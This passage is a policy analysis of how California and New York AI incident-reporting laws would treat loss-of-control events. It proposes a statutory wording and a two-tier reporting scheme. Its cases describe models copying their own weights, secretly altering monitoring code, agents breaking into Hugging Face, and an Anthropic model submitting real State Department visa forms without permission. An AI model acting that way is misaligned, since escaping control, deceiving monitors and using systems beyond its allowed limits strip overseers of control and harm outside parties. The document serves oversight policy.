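- the model's weights escape, or someone steals, misuses, accidentally releases or gains unauthorised access to them;
- technical or administrative controls fail critically;
- someone uses the model without authority to cause or enable a critical harm.

A critical harm meant mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from causes such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or something comparably grave. An incident that made such a harm more likely was enough, even if the harm never happened.

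Case B (successful copying of weights) fits easily if the model is dangerous, because the developer can't switch off the copy. Case D (hidden tampering with monitoring code) probably fits too, since a control has failed and the risk is higher while nobody is watching. In case C (the break-in during a test), the agents did something nobody requested, but the developer could dispute how close the agents came to causing a critical harm.

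In Case A (the blocked copying of weights), no user asked the model to copy itself, but the block held, so it is hard to see how the incident increased any risk. If the model was inclined to escape, it was presumably just as inclined the day before, and the attempt only revealed that risk.

### Would SB 1047 have covered the July attack?

Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that it would have, because an event could qualify in several ways.

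At least two of them fit the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were doing something no user had requested, and the isolation meant to contain them failed. SB 1047's definition did not exclude evaluations, so OpenAI would not have had one of the better defences it has under SB 53.

The developer could still have disputed the risk, since nobody has reported an injury or a very large loss, and the target was a company that hosts datasets, not a power grid. The state could have answered that about 700 agents had carried out an intrusion unsupervised, which showed what they might do to a more important target. The parties would have much the same argument under SB 53's deception ground, but under SB 1047 the state wouldn't first have had to prove deception. Wiener is probably right, though a court could have disagreed.

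The bill might not have produced a much faster report. It gave developers 72 hours to tell the attorney general, with a reasonable-belief trigger like the one New York later adopted. Counting from 20 July, when OpenAI linked the attack to its agents, the report would have been due on 23 July, two days after the company's public statement. The bill might have helped more by requiring an earlier warning. An OpenAI team saw the forbidden internet access in late May, about six weeks before the attack. If that had been enough for a reasonable belief that the risk had increased, the state would have been warned while the agents were still inside a test. But the May activity looked much less serious at the time, so it may well not have met that standard.

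### New York's first version

The RAISE bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 borrowed SB 1047's list but changed how an incident had to relate to risk. A "safety incident" had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, which the bill set at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

This small change matters in case A, because a blocked attempt can be good evidence that the risk is higher than the developer thought, even if the attempt doesn't increase the risk. If the developer had assessed the model as having no tendency to copy itself, the attempt would probably be reportable. Cases B and D would probably be reportable too, and so would case C if the break-in showed abilities that could cause harm on the necessary scale.

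The definition is weak because evidence of an increase requires a baseline. A developer that already expects its model to attempt an escape learns little from an attempt, so it could argue that it has nothing to report, while a more optimistic developer would have to file a report. New York's lawmakers never had to resolve this problem, because their 2026 amendment replaced the definition with California's.

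### How SB 53 became narrower

Earlier drafts of SB 53 simply listed some events, without requiring harm. In July 2025, Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmaker Pushes AI Firms to Release Safety Policies* (2025) gave the theft of sensitive technical details as an example of what companies would have to report. By September, lawmakers had narrowed certain categories to incidents "that actually result in harm", according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. These presumably included the categories for model weights and loss of control, both of which now require death or injury.

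Without that condition, the developer would have to report case B, and nobody would need to argue about future catastrophes. Case C would probably qualify as a loss of control. This kind of rule is easier to apply than a risk test, because an engineer can usually find out whether weights have left the company but may struggle to say how much more likely a disaster has become. But it also covers trivial events, such as the theft of an obsolete model that anyone could replace.

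The narrowing also seems to have created the gap in California's emergency rule. Another California State Assembly analysis, from July 2025, describes amendments that required a warning within 24 hours if a critical incident presented an imminent threat. When the escape of weights was itself a critical incident, that rule would have covered an escaped copy preparing to attack a hospital, but it no longer did once an escape had to involve an injury to count as a critical incident.

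Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the law to tech industry lobbying. That doesn't show that companies asked for this particular change, and there were respectable reasons for it, including the number of reports a wider rule might produce.

### OpenAI's request

In August 2026, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation and to report incidents in which a model bypassed a third party's security.

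The reporting change would cover case C. It would cover case B only if the model broke into the server that received its weights, because renting a server would not bypass anyone's security. It would still not cover cases A and D, because everything happened on the developer's own systems. OpenAI's proposal would therefore add reports mainly of incidents that a victim might have noticed anyway. The monitoring duty would help developers find attempts like A and D, but they would not have to tell anyone about them.

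An episode that Anthropic disclosed in October shows another limit. According to Hoefer, Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. In May and August, it filed a total of 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised. The model bypassed no security, so OpenAI's wording would not cover the episode, even though the model was acting on a live government service without permission.

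### California's November report

Newsom's executive order of 18 September asked state agencies about reporting loss-of-control incidents. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. The order could not change a definition in a statute, so it led to recommendations for the legislature.

The state published these proposals on 18 November as *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The Government Operations Agency prepared the document after consulting Cal OES and four outside experts, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* summarises the reporting proposal as covering any loss of control, even if no one was hurt. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous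 OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours.

There would also be a 24-hour deadline for imminent catastrophic risks, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. The drafters should be careful about replacing the present 24-hour rule with this one, which would be narrower because the present rule protects even one person in imminent danger.

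The recommendations also call for independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. SB 53 already covers unreleased frontier models, so California does not need a new rule on internal use for incident reports, but the law's definition of an incident is the obstacle to covering attempts.

"Any loss of control" may not cover case A. If the developer's controls blocked the transfer, the developer can say that it never lost control. Case D is also uncertain. The model was still on the company's machines and staff could still switch it off, but for a while they could not see what it was doing. Whether this counts depends on how "loss of control" is defined, and SB 53 does not define it, which is a common problem. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* recommends that governments and developers agree on a shared definition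 and on criteria for detection, and finds no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

The table compares these texts. For the November report, it relies on Wiblin's summary of the proposal.

| Text | Case A | Case B | Case C | Case D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Doubtful | Yes, if the model is dangerous | Probably | Probably |
| RAISE bill (June 2025) | Probably, if the attempt was unexpected | Probably | Probably | Probably |
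| SB 53 before the harm condition (2025) | Only if access to the weights was enough | Yes | Probably | Probably, as deception |
| OpenAI's request (August 2026) | No | Only if the model broke into the server | Yes | No |
| California's report (November 2026) | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Depends on the definition |

### A possible wording

The October federal practices offer a better starting point, because they ask whether the model took significant uninstructed actions that compromised its operator's limits or oversight. A statute could turn that idea into a list of observable events:

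> A developer must report any event in which a frontier model, without the developer's instruction, (a) copies its weights out of secure storage or attempts to do so; (b) uses a computer system outside the limits the developer has set; or (c) disables, alters or deceives a safeguard or monitoring system.

Paragraph (a) covers cases A and B, (b) covers case C, and (c) covers case D. The developer does not have to wait for an injury or predict a catastrophe before reporting. Anthropic would also have to report the visa applications, because the test is what the developer allowed, and Anthropic had not allowed the model to use the real form.

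On its own, this wording would cover far too much. A coding agent that turns off a faulty alert to finish a job has disabled a monitoring system, even if it says so. The rule therefore needs a second part that separates urgent reports from routine ones. A developer could have 48 hours to report an event if the weights left its control, the model acted on an outsider's system, or the model concealed what it had done. The developer would report everything else in a quarterly summary, with a count of each type of attempt and a short description of any type it had not seen before.

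Under this version, the developer would have to report cases B, C and D by 09:00 on Wednesday 3 March 2027. Case A would appear in the next summary, unless the model had disguised the transfer, which would make the 48-hour deadline apply. Large developers already send California a summary of internal risk every three months, so the state could add the counts to that. Smaller frontier developers don't send one, so they would need a separate short form.

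Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed another way to separate incidents, grading them as deviation, bounded loss of control or strict loss of control. These grades could help officials decide how to respond, but they would be hard to use as a reporting trigger. A developer may know within hours that a log is false but need weeks to judge how serious the loss of control was.

The exclusion for tests also needs rewriting. SB 53 refers to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", so a vague test plan can excuse more conduct than a specific one. A new law could exclude only conduct that a dated plan specifically named before the test and that stayed inside the test environment. A test meant to make a model lie to its overseers would remain exempt, but the July attack would not, because the agents left the environment.

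Finally, the law should treat connected events as one incident. A single report with later updates would tell officials much more than a separate report for each of the agents' edits to the German site DseWiki.

### Too many reports

Even with two tiers, an office could receive more reports than it can handle. OpenAI has admitted that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, which is the best available figure. If all of those incidents had happened in one year, and five developers had similar records, the total would be about 400, or eight a week. A small specialist team could probably handle that many, but it could not handle thousands of individual reports of blocked attempts, so those belong in a summary.

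The number of reports may rise quickly as companies run more agents. Lawyers may advise clients to file everything within 48 hours, since an unnecessary report is little trouble and a missing one can lead to a penalty. How officials sort the reports would then matter more than the rule's definition. In the Medicare breach, Australian officials were slow to read even a single email.

The Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues concludes that California will need both to sort the reports and to get enough information on serious incidents. The state's current four-item form does not help much with either task. A few fixed questions would be more useful, such as whether the attempt succeeded, whether the model is still running, and whether anyone outside the company needs a warning. Michael Chen, a member of the report's writing group, has since joined Cal OES, so the office has at least some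 relevant expertise.

Cal OES, which administers SB 53, fairly describes the law as not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident. But that is a weak argument against changing it, because a rule about what a model did without instruction would still exclude most ordinary incidents, such as an employee falling for a phishing email. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said in August that it was "no secret" that no frontier company met the reporting thresholds when SB 53 passed. Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, told Mission Local that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The events of 2026 seem to be a good reason to update it.

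### A penalty for testing hard

A company that runs 10,000 tests will find more attempts than one that runs 100. If officials or journalists compare the totals, the more careful company looks worse. That company may also worry that the attorney general will use its reports in a lawsuit like the one against OpenAI. Both concerns give a developer a reason to test less or to avoid writing down what it finds.

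The exclusion for planned tests removes part of this problem. Reporting the number of tests or sessions alongside the number of attempts would help with comparisons, but tests differ so much that even the rates would be easy to misread. A law could also provide, as the recitals to the EU's Code of Practice do, that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

A duty to monitor would address the incentive more directly, because a company could no longer keep its count of blocked attempts low by not looking for them. Someone would also have to check the count. The November recommendations include licensed auditors, whom the state might assign instead of letting companies choose their own. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to keep good relationships with the labs. An auditor under that pressure might hesitate to challenge a suspiciously low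 count.

### What aviation can teach

Supporters of near-miss reporting often point to aviation. NASA has run the US Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send NASA confidential accounts of dangerous events, and it removes the names before sharing the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the Federal Aviation Administration, though this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

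Aviation law also requires reports of some events that hurt nobody. An aircraft operator must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls. The list is short and specific, and an operator does not have to calculate whether a fire increased the risk of a crash. This requirement is a closer model for cases B and D than the voluntary system.

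The comparison is imperfect because NASA can keep one pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands, while only a few companies could file a report about a frontier model, and the details would often identify which one. Penalty protection also suits an individual who makes an honest mistake better than a company that deliberately tests a model with some of its safeguards turned off. If California offered protection, it should probably cover the failure that a company reports but still let the state act on any reckless conduct that led to it.

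A pilot can report without asking the airline, whereas SB 53 puts the reporting duty on the developer. Engineers would need protection to report independently in the same way. The November report recommends extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, which would help the outside testers whom SB 53 left out. Radar also usually records two aircraft passing too close together, and neither pilot can edit that record, but in case D the model may have altered the record the engineer would need.

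### Keeping reports secret

A detailed report on a blocked attempt could show an attacker where a developer's defences are weak. A collection of such reports from every major company would be even more valuable to a foreign intelligence service. This is a good reason to keep technical details out of the first report. The developer can say that a model tried to copy its weights, and what stopped it, without describing the flaw the model used. It can then give the details to a few officials through a secure channel.

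The legislature could restrict the technical part of an incident report to staff who need to know it, as SB 53 does for summaries of internal risk. It should also protect every report made in good faith, even if the event turns out not to qualify, because the present exemption may not cover precautionary reports.

Too much secrecy would defeat some of the purpose of reporting. If a model finds a new way past a common sandbox, other developers need to know before their own models find it. Officials could warn them once the first company had fixed the flaw, without naming that company. The public could wait for an annual count, though California's existing annual report will not include blocked attempts unless the definition changes.

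### Conflicting deadlines and federal law

A developer can already face several deadlines for one event. New York's deadline is currently earlier than California's, but under a 48-hour rule, California's report on case D would be due a day before New York's. The developer could manage this if both states accepted the same form and defined the incident the same way. If California alone adopted the wider rule, the developer would have to report case B to California within two days but probably wouldn't have to report it to New York.

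A federal standard could solve this, but it would be harder to use if California's rule were stricter, because fewer federal schemes would be substantially equivalent to that rule. Wiener told a Washington conference in February that SB 53 would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). It would probably be harder to persuade Congress to adopt a much broader version.

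Congress could instead override the state rules. Wiblin reports hearing in Washington that this is "basically off the table" for the session that ends in January, and he doubts that the new Congress will have the votes. He sees a greater risk in the courts, where companies might bring free-speech claims or argue that California is regulating conduct beyond its borders. The free-speech claim seems fairly weak for incident reports, because a confidential, factual report to an emergency agency is easier to defend than a compulsory public statement about risk. The territorial claim may be stronger, because SB 53, unlike New York's law, does not require a link to the state. Adding that requirement would reduce the legal risk but exclude some models.

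### When California could change the law

On 23 November, Newsom said that his administration had drafted legislation and wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). He expected the next administration to finish the work if he could not, but "five, six months later" (KALW, *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office*, 2026).

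That delay now looks likely. The new legislature meets on 7 December for an organising session of only about two hours, then recesses until 4 January. In KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session* (2026), Chris Micheli, an expert on the legislature, says that unfinished bills from the previous session have expired and that a special session in December is unlikely. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, takes office on 4 January. Wiblin notes that Becerra named incident reporting as one of the parts of the plan he welcomed.

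By default, a law passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. A law passed in a special session needs only a simple majority and would take effect about three months after the session ended. An urgency measure takes effect as soon as it is signed but needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats, but they would have to stay almost united on a bill that some companies will oppose. Of these, only an urgency measure could realistically be in force by 1 March 2027, and lawmakers would have eight weeks after returning from recess to pass it.
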